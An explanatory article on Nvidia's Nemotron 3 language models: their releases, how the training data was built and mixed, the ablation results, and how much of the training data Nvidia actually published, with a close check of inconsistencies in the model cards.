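# Nvidia's Nemotron 3 release: training data, training recipes, licences, and how its openness compares with other labs

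## What Nvidia released, and when

Nemotron 3 is a family of large language models from Nvidia, the US maker of AI chips. A language model is a program that reads a text and writes a continuation of it; with enough training, it can answer questions, write software and operate other programs. The three models, from smallest to largest, are Nano, Super and Ultra, and anyone can download them. Many other companies also offer their models for download, but most don't publish the text they trained them on or the code and settings they used for training. Nvidia published much of this material, but some is missing, and it takes some work to find out what.

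### How a language model is made

The first and longest stage is pretraining. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch of predictions the training code adjusts the model's weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The weights are the billions of numbers that the model learns in training, and together with its code they are enough to run it. Nvidia pretrained Nano and Super on 25 trillion tokens each. Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

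Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on written examples of good answers. Super trained on about 7 million of them, according to Nvidia's developer post *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super*. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task without an example answer to copy, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, an attempt to repair a faulty program can be scored by running that program's tests. An RL environment is a set of tasks with the software that runs and scores the attempts. Super made about 1.2 million attempts across 21 environment configurations.

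### What a developer can publish

A developer can publish what comes out of these stages, what goes into them, or both. Publishing only the final weights, called a weights-only release, lets outsiders run the model and train it further. A hospital, for example, could use Nano to summarise patient records on its own computers without sending anything to Nvidia.

The base model matters to people who want to do their own post-training or measure what pretraining alone achieved. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B without one, so Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), includes OpenAI's model in its comparison of finished models but not in its comparison of base models.

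Outsiders can inspect the training data, for instance for leaked test questions, and train their own models on it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the Ultra technical report, describes a training experiment of Nvidia's own. Nvidia's researchers took a partly trained Nano, at 14.9 trillion tokens, and trained it on 100 billion more, with a new collection of legal texts and questions in the mix. Average accuracy on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, rose from 64.6% to 74.7%. Because Nvidia published the legal collection, another laboratory can add it to a different model's training data and see whether that model also improves. It can also check how closely the training questions resemble the test, which seems worth doing because one of the datasets has "LegalBench" in its name. Repeating the experiment exactly is harder because the partly trained Nano is not among the checkpoints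 (saved copies of a model's weights) that Nvidia lists in the Nano report.

A recipe is the code, configuration and settings for a training stage. A lab that wants a model for Swedish could use Super's recipe, replace some of the English text with Swedish, and test the result on a much smaller model before spending a lot of money.

Outsiders also need the evaluation code, the software behind the published test scores, to check those scores. In March 2026 Nvidia reported that Super scored 85.6% on PinchBench, a test of models that drive software agents. In August, on the model card (the documentation page that goes with a download) of a newer model, Nvidia (2026) put Super at 80.4% on PinchBench. The test or its settings may have changed in between, but without the code for both runs, readers can't find out and have to take both scores on trust.

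### The three models

Nvidia published Nano, the smallest Nemotron 3 model, in December 2025, together with a white paper about the whole family. Super followed on 11 March 2026, according to a copy of Nvidia's model card uploaded with *slate 120b v1*, a derived model. Ultra came out on 4 June 2026, according to Nvidia's model card (2026), and Nvidia's research site calls it the "final and best model" of the family.

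All three models combine many Mamba-2 layers, which carry a running summary of fixed size through a text, with a few attention layers, which can look back at any part of it. Mixture-of-experts layers are placed among these. Each contains many small sub-networks, and a router picks a few of them for every token (6 of 128 in Nano, 22 of 512 in Super and Ultra). The table below therefore gives two sizes for each model: total parameters, which are all of its weights, and active parameters, which are those it uses for any one token. The figures for Super come from its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

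| | Nano | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 4 June 2026 |
| Total parameters | 31.6 billion | 120.6 billion | 550 billion |
| Active parameters | 3.2 billion | 12.1 billion | 55 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 25 trillion | 25 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Share of these in the final, higher-quality phase | 1.5 trillion | 5 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Final model, by number format | 16-bit, 8-bit | 16-bit, 8-bit, 4-bit | 16-bit, 4-bit |
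| Other checkpoints | Base model, reward model | Base model, reward model | Base model, reward model |
| New pretraining datasets | Nemotron-CC-v2.1, Nemotron-CC-Code-v1, Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v2, Nemotron-Pretraining-Specialized-v1 | Nemotron-Pretraining-Specialized-v1.1 | Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v3, Nemotron-Pretraining-Legal-v1, Nemotron-Pretraining-Specialized-v1.2 |
| New post-training data | Nemotron-SFT-Data, Nemotron-RL-Data | Nemotron-Super-Post-Training-Data | Nemotron-Posttraining-v3 |
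| Recipes | Nemotron repository on GitHub | Same repository | Same repository |
| Technical report | *Nemotron 3 Nano* | *Nemotron 3 Super* | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

The active parameter counts listed for Nano and Super leave out the embeddings, the weights that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers. Including them brings the counts to 3.6 and 12.7 billion. The number format mostly affects how much memory a model needs. At two bytes per parameter, the 16-bit Ultra takes up about 1.1 terabytes, and the 4-bit copy takes up somewhat more than a quarter of that. The reward model is the second model that scored chat answers during RL. Users need it only if they want to repeat or modify that stage.

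The dataset rows show only what Nvidia listed as new with each model. Ultra's training also used data that Nvidia had published with Nano, Super and earlier Nemotron generations, so anyone who wants Ultra's corpus has to combine the new datasets with those earlier ones. The datasets and checkpoints are on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and the recipes are on the code-sharing site GitHub.

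For people who only want to use the models, the age of the data may matter more. Super's pretraining text ends in June 2025, according to Nvidia's model card *nemotron 3 super 120b a12b*. Ultra's ends in September 2025. The Nemotron name also covers models beyond these three. Nvidia's *LLM Info* lists Nano Omni, which handles more than text, and separate lines for document parsing, retrieval, speech and safety filtering.

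### The promise of December 2025

In the white paper released with Nano, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia promised to publish the weights, the pre- and post-training software, the recipes and "all data for which we hold redistribution rights". The condition on data limits the promise considerably, because a company may have the right to train on a text but not to distribute copies of it, for example when it buys a dataset from a vendor under contract. Nvidia did not say how much data the condition excludes. Outsiders also cannot check whether Nvidia has fully kept the promise, because they would need a list of the rights it holds.

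Nvidia words the commitment in two other ways in the same white paper. The introduction refers to "over 10 trillion tokens of datasets", and the closing section refers to "most of the training data". Of the three versions, "most" is the safest guide to what a downloader should expect.

Nvidia says in its post on Super that the 25 trillion pretraining tokens contain 10 trillion unique tokens. Training passes over some text more than once, so the 10 trillion figure does not mean that the other 15 trillion are missing. The pretraining collections on Nvidia's August 2026 model card add up to about 12 trillion tokens, enough to meet the 10 trillion figure by volume. But more than half of that is older web text that Nvidia had already published for the previous generation of Nemotron.

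As Nvidia released the larger models, it dropped the qualification from its headline claims. It called Super "fully open" in the same post where it said it was releasing about 10 of the 37 datasets used in RL. In the abstract of the Ultra report, it writes of open-sourcing "the training data and recipe", without the word "most". The December wording is still more accurate.

### Nemotron 3.5 and Nemotron 4

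Nvidia has kept building on the three base models. On 11 August 2026 it released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model about the size of Nano. The lower PinchBench score for Super comes from Lightning's model card, where Nvidia also says it is releasing the final pretraining and post-training data with the model. Anyone can access a sample, but the remaining code, mathematics and multilingual data requires approval. Nvidia also lists private datasets that outsiders cannot get, including coding problems from the recruitment-test company HackerRank.

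The model card appears rushed. Its instructions for running Lightning on a home graphics card link to an Nvidia code server, next to a leftover note to substitute a public address before publication. More seriously, the card states that Nvidia pretrained Lightning in a 4-bit number format. But according to the October technical report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia started Lightning from Nano's base model, which it had trained in 16-bit. The report is much more detailed than the card and probably more reliable.

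Two more models followed in October. Dotson (2026) reported the expansion on 15 October in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*. A week later, Kari Briski (2026), Nvidia's vice-president for open models, named the models as Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*. Super VL accepts images and video as well as text. To make it, Nvidia trained the base model of Nemotron 3 Super on a further trillion tokens to imitate the probabilities that Ultra's base model assigns, then put it through several more rounds of training. Super VL beats Ultra on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, with less than a quarter of Ultra's active parameters, so Ultra is no longer the obvious choice for coding.

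In the October report, Nvidia says it is also releasing pretraining and post-training datasets and training recipes with these models' checkpoints. For the largest new item, about 2.8 trillion tokens of synthetic text in 22 Indian languages, it says instead that it "will release the broader corpus publicly". Bolt has 74 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. The page for Unsloth's repackaged copy, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, has dataset tags that point to Nvidia's public pretraining and post-training collections. Nvidia has since announced an open chemistry dataset and post-training recipes for scientific uses of Super VL.

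Nvidia has not yet released Nemotron 4. In August, Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) relayed a report by the technology publication The Information that Nvidia was working on a model of that size. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced that it would release the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, in early 2027. Ultra and Lightning versions are to follow, but Nvidia gave no dates for them. Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a small model for routing tasks between agents, is due in mid-December.

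Nvidia has so far been vaguer about the data for Nemotron 4 than it was about the data for Nemotron 3. It did not disclose how large Nemotron 4 Super is, and *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) points out that it also did not disclose what it is training the model on. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), reported Briski as saying that companies can use Nvidia's models, training datasets and tools for post-training on their own premises. Her remark concerns what customers can adapt, and it commits Nvidia to far less than the December 2025 white paper did.

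## What the pretraining data contains and how it was made

Nvidia published about 12 trillion tokens of pretraining data for Nemotron 3. About three quarters is web text, and language models wrote or rewrote roughly half of that web text. Nvidia (2026) gives token counts for six groups of datasets on Ultra's model card. The right-hand column of the table shows which models Nvidia first released them with. Nano 2, from the previous generation, came out in August 2025.

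| Datasets | Tokens | Contents | First released with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-v2 and v2.1 | 9.1 trillion | Web pages, plus rephrased and translated versions | Nano 2 (v2), Nano (v2.1) |
| Nemotron-CC-Code-v1 | 428 billion | Web pages that contain program code | Nano |
| Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v1, v2 and v3 | 1.7 trillion | Code from GitHub and synthetic code | Nano 2 (v1), Nano (v2), Ultra (v3) |
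| Nemotron-CC-Math-v1 | 133 billion | Web pages that contain mathematics | Nano 2 |
| Nemotron-Pretraining-Specialized-v1, v1.1 and v1.2; Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1 | 660 billion | Mostly synthetic questions, solutions and articles | Nano (v1), Super (v1.1), Ultra (v1.2); Nano 2 (SFT-v1) |
| Nemotron-Pretraining-Legal-v1 | 4.3 billion | Regulations, case summaries and legal questions | Ultra |

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) says the August 2025 datasets made up most of that model's pretraining data. Nemotron 3 reuses and adds to those datasets.

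The figures in *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, Nvidia's page for Nemotron-CC-v2, add up to 5.9 trillion tokens for that dataset, and Nvidia puts v2.1 at a little over 2.5 trillion. Together they make 8.4 trillion, which is 0.7 trillion short of the stated total, and Nvidia does not explain the difference. The total for GitHub code appears to include 747 billion tokens that Nvidia released only as metadata, from which users have to reconstruct the dataset themselves. Counting the tokens after downloading would give anyone planning a training run a more reliable figure.

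### From web page to training text

The web text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web and publishes each copy as a snapshot. Nvidia used 110 snapshots, dating from 2013 to June 2025. It developed the basic procedure before Nemotron 3, for a dataset called Nemotron-CC, and has kept extending it.

Nvidia first keeps only the English pages, then removes duplicates in two ways. Fuzzy deduplication deletes pages that are nearly the same as another page anywhere in the collection, such as copies of a news agency story on different newspapers' sites. Exact substring deduplication deletes long passages that recur word for word, such as cookie notices.

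Next, several classifiers, small models that sort texts into categories, score each page for quality. Nvidia borrowed some of them from two other open web datasets, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The scores determine each page's quality band, and Nvidia used only the medium, medium-high and high bands to train Nemotron 3. Nvidia also has older, simpler filters that apply fixed rules or drop text that a language model predicts badly. According to Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC*, switching off the fixed rules for high-quality pages yields more good text without hurting accuracy.

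After the filtering, a language model rewrites many of the remaining pages. Nvidia says that rewriting poor pages removes noise and errors, and that rewriting good pages produces more text of the same quality. Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC Task Reference* lists prompts for five tasks: paraphrasing a page in the style of Wikipedia, condensing it, writing varied questions and answers about it, extracting the knowledge in it, and turning that knowledge into a list. A blog post about sourdough, for example, could become an encyclopedia paragraph, a summary, and a set of questions and answers about yeast.

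In v2, Nvidia rephrased only pages from the high band. Of the dataset's 5.9 trillion tokens, 3.4 trillion are original web text. Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct, a small model from the French company Mistral, generated 1.6 trillion, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, generated 0.9 trillion. The synthetic part includes 558 billion tokens of translated questions and answers in 15 languages.

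For v2.1, Nvidia added three new snapshots and used the Qwen model to apply all five prompts to the medium-high band of all 110 snapshots. This rephrasing produced 2.1 trillion of the 2.5 trillion new tokens, so most of what is new in v2.1 is wording. Nvidia counts these tokens as unique because the text differs from the original, but a rephrased page contains the same facts, apart from any that the Qwen model dropped or made up.

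For pretraining a base model, Nvidia suggests starting with v2.1, CC-Math-v1, CC-Code-v1 and Nemotron-ClimbMix. The list doesn't include v2, which has far more of the original web pages, so a developer who wants plenty of human-written text will also want v2.

Nvidia also searched for good pages in nine other languages, including Chinese, German and Russian. It used the Qwen model to translate them into English, sorted the translations with the classifiers, and kept only those in the high and medium-high bands. After Nano's training had begun, Nvidia found that the classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative translations, such as everyday conversations and advertisements. Before publishing the dataset, it used a language model to filter it again, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens. In an internal test, the cleaned version gave slightly better results.

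The public data is a little better than the data Nano was trained on, but because it is different, even a team with Nvidia's budget could not use it to repeat Nano's pretraining exactly. The cleaner version is surely more useful for most users.

### Code from web pages and GitHub

Ordinary software for extracting text from web pages often damages program code. Python, for example, uses indentation to group lines, so an extractor that strips leading spaces breaks the program.

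To build CC-Code-v1, Nvidia first used a fast pattern-matching classifier to find web pages that contain code. It then converted each page to text with Lynx, a text-only browser that preserves the layout of code. Microsoft's language model Phi-4 removed menus and other boilerplate while keeping the code, configuration blocks, technical references and formulas. Another classifier then dropped pages that were not about programming and kept those with substantial or complete code.

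Nvidia originally designed this procedure for CC-Math-v1, because extractors damage formulas in much the same way. During the clean-up, Phi-4 also converts equations into LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics. *Nemotron-CC-Math* reports that the dataset beat three other open collections, FineMath, MegaMath and OpenWebMath, on mathematics tests, with similar or better results on code and general reasoning.

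The GitHub datasets hold source files instead of web pages. Nvidia collected public code, then removed duplicates, low-quality files and files whose licences were not on its list of permissive ones. Code-v2 added repositories that the first version had missed and newer code up to 15 April 2025. Code-v3 added 173 billion tokens and extended the cut-off to 30 September 2025. Hugging Face lists the size of Nvidia's *Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v3* as between 100 million and 1 billion rows.

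For Code-v2, Nvidia also used Qwen3-32B to generate new material from the source files. The model wrote questions and answers about the code, conversations between a student and a teacher, and code reviews in dialogue form. It also rewrote all of the Python files. Nvidia used some prompts to improve style and others to make the programs more efficient and remove their dependence on outside files. It then checked the results for syntax errors and used Pylint, which flags likely mistakes and poor style, to assess whether the rewriting had improved each file.

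The same model converted all the Python files into C++, which gave Nvidia more C++ to train on. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia reports that both the rewriting and the conversion improved the code its models produce, but it gives no scores for either. It also doesn't describe any check that the C++ files compile or do the same thing as the originals.

### Synthetic questions and legal texts

The Specialized datasets are much smaller, at about 320 billion tokens. Their row of the table lists 660 billion, but about half of those belong to the older SFT-v1 dataset. Specialized-v1 includes Wikipedia articles that a Qwen model tidied up, textbook sections based on mathematical web pages, and long articles that develop a scientific algorithm in Python. It also includes programming problems made with a method that Nvidia calls InfiniByte, which adds a concept from physics, chemistry or mathematics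 to a programming contest problem, either to disguise the problem or to make it harder.

The 4.3 million STEM reasoning examples in Specialized-v1 took the most elaborate preparation. Nvidia started with Essential-Web, a public collection of web pages labelled by topic, level and quality. It kept the roughly 14 million English documents at undergraduate or graduate level whose labels indicated advanced reasoning and correct, undamaged text.

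Nvidia then ordered these documents so that it could stop at any point in the list and still have a wide spread of topics. Its software took documents from physics, chemistry, mathematics and other fields in turn, and rotated through the subfields in the same way. Nvidia generated examples from the first 9 million documents but trained only on those from the first 4.5 million. From longer documents it took a random passage of up to 4,096 characters.

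Next, Nvidia gave each passage to a large reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, and asked it to write a difficult graduate-level question on the material that would make sense to someone who had not seen the passage. In a separate step, the same model answered the question without the passage, so it had to work the answer out. Nvidia removed some quirks of the Qwen model's style and combined the question, reasoning and answer into one example.

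The whole set has 31.7 billion tokens, or about 7,400 per example. According to the Nano report, Nvidia limited the reasoning and answer to 8,192 characters. The limit was probably 8,192 tokens, because 7,400 tokens of normal text would be several times longer than 8,192 characters.

Nvidia doesn't describe any step for checking whether the answers are correct. The questions are new, so no answer key exists, and the Qwen model's mistakes presumably went into the data. Nvidia was more careful with a set of multiple-choice questions in Specialized-v1.1. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered each question several times, and Nvidia kept only the solutions that agreed with the most common answer. This removes occasional mistakes but can miss those the model makes consistently.

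Specialized-v1.1 also contains 15 million Python problems with solutions. *Code Concepts* (2026) presents this dataset as a way to supply material aimed at particular skills, which broad pretraining data can lack. According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, Nvidia extracted 91 programming concepts from HumanEval, a well-known test of short Python problems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B combined up to four concepts at a time into about 14 million new problems, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B wrote several solutions for each. Nvidia discarded solutions with extra imports or invalid Python. It does not mention running the solutions, so one could pass these checks and still give the wrong output.

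The largest part of Specialized-v1.2 is 35 billion tokens of factual questions. Nvidia extracted statements from FineWiki, a cleaned-up copy of Wikipedia, and used a Qwen model to turn each one into a short-answer or multiple-choice question. The questions are very detailed, and several are about the asteroid 11665 Dirichlet, including its diameter in miles and its orbital period in days.

Legal-v1 is a mixture of real and synthetic text. Nvidia copied US federal regulations, most of California's regulations and opinions on judicial ethics from New York courts. It also used a Qwen model to write 5.4 million summaries of court cases. Other parts train narrower skills, such as recognising a type of contract clause, deciding whether a paragraph of a judgment states facts or applies a rule, and identifying whether a Canadian appeal succeeded. One set has questions about whether the parties to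 an American lawsuit come from different states, which can determine whether a federal court may hear the case. Nvidia generated these from templates with random names, states and legal claims.

Many of the specialised sets consist of questions and answers of the kind that developers normally save for SFT. By including them in pretraining, Nvidia has made its base models better at tests before any post-training. Because the base models were trained on a large number of worked exercises, they may not suit researchers who want a model that has learned mainly from ordinary text.

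### How Nvidia mixed the data

Nvidia gave each data source a weight that determines how often the training software draws from it. Sources of similar estimated quality got similar weights, and better sources got higher ones. The model can therefore see a small, good source such as Wikipedia several times but only part of a larger one.

Nvidia also changes the mixture during training, favouring variety in the first phase and quality in the second. The first phase made up 94% of pretraining for Nano, 80% for Super and about 75% for Ultra. For all three models, the second phase overlapped with the period when Nvidia gradually lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the weights. Researchers often save their best data for this period because the model has less time afterwards to lose what it learned.

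Ultra's first pretraining phase used 15 trillion tokens and its second used 5 trillion. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, web text, both original and synthetic, made up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second, or roughly 9.3 trillion tokens (46%) of the total. The rest came from 14 other categories, including code, mathematics, academic and legal texts, Wikipedia, SFT-style examples and text in 11 languages other than English. Nvidia also used FinePDFs, a public collection of text from PDF files, and gave a filtered version of it more weight in the second phase.

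Nvidia arrived at the 15-to-5 split partly because Ultra's prediction error began to rise and training became unstable at around 16 trillion tokens. Nvidia went back to a copy of the model from about 15 trillion tokens, started lowering the learning rate immediately, and cut the planned run to 20 trillion tokens. It never found the cause of the instability. The split is an example of what worked, but not necessarily a ratio that Nvidia found to be the best.

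In a short further stage, Nvidia trained Ultra on 33 billion tokens to prepare it for very long documents. Of these tokens, 46% were long-document data and 54% were text from the second-phase mixture. In 92% of the training steps, the sequences were about a million tokens long. The remaining steps used much shorter sequences, including mathematics and code exercises, to maintain Ultra's performance on ordinary tests.

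### What the tests of the data show

Nvidia tested several of the smaller datasets by adding them to the training of Nano. These tests are ablations, experiments that add or remove one ingredient to measure its effect. Each test in the table covered 100 billion tokens of training. Nvidia made the "task-seeded" questions by using examples from the training portions of public tests and other datasets as models for new questions. In the Ultra report, Nvidia describes the starting model for the test of these questions only as a Nemotron base checkpoint, but *Task-Seeded Synthetic Q&A Generation for Nemotron Pretraining* identifies it as Nano.

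| Data added | Starting point | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Legal texts and questions | Nano at 14.9 trillion tokens | LegalBench: 64.6 to 74.7 |
| Fact-seeking questions | A partly trained Nano | SimpleQA, as multiple choice: 40.24 to 50.16 |
| Task-seeded questions | Nano | GPQA: 30.8 to 41.9; MMLU-Pro: 64.8 to 66.6; code: 73.2 to 75.1; common sense: 72.9 to 74.5; mathematics: 87.6 to 87.9 |
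| Multiple-choice questions from Specialized-v1.1 | Nano at 24.9 trillion tokens | MMLU: 77.22 to 77.51; MATH Level 5: 78.55 to 79.05; AIME 2024: 53.3 to 56.7; MBPP: 74.8 to 75.2 |
| Algorithmic Python problems | Nano, with the last 100 billion tokens redone | HumanEval, MBPP and CRUXEval-O: gains of 1 to 2 points |

MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams across many subjects, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions. SimpleQA consists of questions with short factual answers. MATH Level 5 and AIME contain competition mathematics problems. MBPP and CRUXEval-O, like HumanEval, involve short Python programs.

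Each experiment uses a hundred billion tokens, or 0.4% of Nano's pretraining, so Nvidia can try out many datasets with a small part of the compute needed to train the model again. Starting with a nearly finished model also makes a dataset's effect easier to detect. A new model trained on only 100 billion tokens would do little better than guessing on a test such as GPQA, so a useful dataset might show no effect.

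The results are good evidence that adding the data late in training can raise the score on a related test, but much weaker evidence of how much the same data contributed to Ultra, partly because its share of the training tokens may have been much smaller there. If Nvidia used the whole fact-seeking set once in its experiment, that set made up about a third of the 100 billion tokens, whereas one pass over it in Ultra's second phase would make up only 0.7% of that phase's tokens. Nvidia does not give the actual shares, except for the multiple-choice questions, which accounted for 1 billion of the experiment's 100 billion tokens and had a correspondingly modest effect.

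The best way to test new data is to train two copies of the same model for the same number of tokens, one with the new data and one without it. Nvidia came close to this with the algorithmic Python problems, when it repeated the last part of Nano's training and compared the result with the original. For the legal data, Nvidia doesn't make clear whether 64.6 is the score of a second copy trained without the legal data or of the model before the extra training. If it is the score of the earlier model, some of the ten-point gain could come from the extra 100 billion tokens of good general text.

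Nano's higher SimpleQA score may also reflect practice with multiple-choice questions. The fact-seeking data contains many of them, and Nvidia converted SimpleQA to multiple choice for the test. Nano may have learned more facts, become better at picking an answer from a list, or both. Nvidia could have separated the two effects by adding, for comparison, the same number of multiple-choice questions on something other than facts.

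The largest gain is on GPQA, but it also needs the most caution. The two scores correspond to 61 and 83 correct answers out of 198, the number of questions in GPQA's commonly used Diamond version. A gain of 22 questions is probably too large to be chance. But Ultra's model card lists GPQA and MMLU-Pro among the datasets from which Nvidia generated the task-seeded questions. Nvidia says it used only their training portions, and the gain is convincing only if the test portions were kept out.

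Some of the smaller differences mean very little. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 56.7% is one more problem solved. MMLU has thousands of questions, but a gain of 0.29 points could still come from variation between training runs. Nvidia does not report repeated runs or margins of error for any of these experiments.

None of the five tests used Super or Ultra, and all measured base models. A larger model may already have learned most of what a small dataset teaches, and post-training may teach the same skills. The tests are directly relevant to developers working on models of about Nano's size, and the legal data looks like the best candidate for them to try first. It is only 4.3 billion tokens, so adding it takes little compute, and Nvidia measured the gain over more than 100 legal tasks.

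For the web data, Nvidia ran longer experiments, training models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. Training on a high-quality part of the original Nemotron-CC gave an MMLU score 5.6 points higher than training on DCLM. The full dataset only matched DCLM on MMLU, but it had four times as many unique tokens of real web text, so a developer can train for longer before repeating pages.

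Nvidia also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Nvidia's model scored 5 points higher on MMLU and 3.1 points higher on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but only 0.5 points higher on average across ten tests. If MMLU and ARC-Challenge were among the ten, it must have averaged slightly lower than Llama on the other eight. Because more than half of its training data came from other sources, the comparison does not isolate the effect of Nemotron-CC.

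These longer experiments are more informative than the 100-billion-token tests because they cover most or all of a model's training. But they tested the original dataset, so they provide no direct evidence about the 2.1 trillion tokens of rephrased medium-high-quality pages in v2.1, which Nvidia produced later with a different model.

All the results above come from Nvidia. Because DCLM and Hugging Face's FineWeb are also public, other researchers can run their own comparison by training identical small models on equal amounts of each corpus and giving them the same tests. Including v2 and v2.1 separately would show whether the rephrased pages are worth adding. Hugging Face counted 26,728 downloads of Nemotron-CC-v2 in a single month, which indicates interest in the data but not how many people trained a model on it.

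## How much of the training data is missing, and what can be checked

Nvidia has published roughly three quarters of the training data for Super and Ultra, measured in tokens. It doesn't state this share, but readers can estimate it from the model cards, which list the datasets behind each model. The estimate is rough because some figures on the cards contradict each other. Some of the published data also consists only of references to files.

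### Adding up the model cards

The data section of Super's model card gives a total of 153 datasets and 15.57 trillion tokens (Nvidia, 2026). It also has a table of the collections Nvidia has released on Hugging Face, which are, in trillions of tokens, the two versions of Nemotron-CC (9.13), CC-Code-v1 (0.43), the first two versions of the GitHub code (1.09), CC-Math-v1 (0.13) and Specialized-v1 (0.34). They add up to 11.12 trillion, or 71% of the total, which leaves about 4.5 trillion tokens outside these collections.

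Nvidia lists 226 datasets and 14.8 trillion tokens on Ultra's model card. The six groups of published datasets contain 12.03 trillion of those tokens, or 81%, which leaves about 2.8 trillion outside those groups.

The same calculation does not work for Nano. The total in the table comes from Nano's model card, Nvidia's *nemotron-3-nano-30b-a3b* (2025), while the figure for its collections comes from Super's card, where Nvidia describes the same five groups as Nano's corpus.

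| | Nano | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets listed | 141 | 153 | 226 |
| Total tokens listed | 10.65 trillion | 15.57 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Tokens in published collections | 11.12 trillion | 11.12 trillion | 12.03 trillion |
| Published share | 104% | 71% | 81% |
| Tokens used in pretraining | 25 trillion | 25 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Average passes over the listed data | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

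Nvidia can't have published more than 100% of Nano's data, so the total on Nano's card is probably out of date. On the card, Nvidia says data collection ended on 1 May 2025, but it also says the pretraining data runs to 25 June and the post-training data to 28 November.

Two of the figures for the collections also look wrong. Super's card lists 336.4 billion tokens for Specialized-v1. On Nvidia's page for the August 2025 datasets, four categories of SFT-style data in a different dataset, SFT-v1, add up to exactly the same number. Nvidia seems to have put the older dataset's figure next to the newer one's name. If Super trained on both, the published data comes to about 11.4 trillion tokens, or 73%.

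The other problem is that Ultra's model card lists 1.7 trillion tokens of GitHub code, while the datasets add up to 1.26 trillion (1.09 trillion in Code-v1 and v2, plus 173 billion added in v3). The gap is almost exactly the size of CC-Code-v1, which has 428 billion tokens, so Nvidia may have counted that dataset twice, once under GitHub code and once in its own row. If so, the published share of Ultra's training data falls to 78%.

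With both corrections, the difference between the two models shrinks from ten percentage points to about five. Nvidia's separate figures for Nemotron-CC leave 0.7 trillion tokens of web text unaccounted for, and these could lower both shares by about another five points.

### What the percentages leave out

The totals probably include post-training data, because Nvidia lists it in the same section, but that data can't explain much of the remainder. Even if each of Super's 7 million SFT examples were 10,000 tokens long, they would add only 70 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the total.

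Overlap is a bigger problem. The cards also have a table of web crawls. Its "English Common Crawl" row, at 3.36 trillion tokens, is the original web text in Nemotron-CC-v2, and its "GitHub Crawl" row is the code in Code-v1. Adding the crawls to Super's published collections gives about 16 trillion tokens. That is more than the card's total, so Nvidia must have removed at least some of the duplicates before calculating the total, but it doesn't explain how.

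Some of the remainder is public data from other organisations, such as FinePDFs, Essential-Web, Wikipedia and scientific papers. Unlike private data, users can get these from the original publishers. But Nvidia doesn't say how many tokens it took from each. For more than half of the public datasets on Super's card, it gives "Legacy Download" instead of a collection date, so outsiders don't know which version to look for.

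The largest item with a known size is a crawl of web pages in 15 languages other than English. It has 812.7 billion tokens, nearly a fifth of what remains for Super, and it isn't in the published collections. Nvidia names the three Common Crawl snapshots it used, so another team could build something similar, but would have to guess some of the filtering because Nvidia switched off some filters for some languages without saying which.

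Another crawl, "English Common Crawl 1.1", has no stated size. It may contain the new pages that Nvidia published in Nemotron-CC-v2.1.

These shares describe the data Nvidia held, which is different from what the models saw during training. Super trained on 25 trillion tokens, so it went through its listed data at least 1.6 times on average, provided the listed total is not too low. Nvidia's own count of 10 trillion unique tokens would make it 2.5 times. But Nvidia did not weight all sources equally. If the unpublished 29% had twice the weight per token of the rest, it would have made up 45% of the text Super trained on.

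There is some evidence of this effect for Ultra. The Nemotron-CC web datasets hold 61% of the tokens on its card, but web text made up only about 46% of its pretraining data. Other sources must have had higher weights, and a larger share of those is unpublished. If all the web text came from the published datasets and the other sources had equal weights, about 74% of the tokens used to pretrain Ultra came from published data, rather than 81%. Nvidia could settle the question by publishing the weight of each dataset.

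### Private datasets

The cards for Super and Ultra both list five private datasets from other companies: Global Regulation (legislation), TAUS Translation Memory (sentences paired with their translations), HackerRank's coding problems, Scale HLE, and RL data for search tasks. A second list contains nine private Nvidia datasets, including Minesweeper and sudoku puzzles, machine-translated science texts, tasks with long documents, and several sets for repairing software.

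Nvidia doesn't give the sizes of the datasets in either list. Most of them look like post-training data, so they are probably small compared with the web text. They could still matter a lot to someone trying to reproduce the finished models, because post-training teaches the skills that most users care about.

The private lists don't include everything that is private. On Ultra's card, Nvidia puts data from the vendors Mercor, Turing and Patronus in a table of its own synthetic datasets rather than in the private lists, although it describes some of this data as purchased. On Super's card, competition coding data from Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade project appears in both the public and private lists under nearly the same name.

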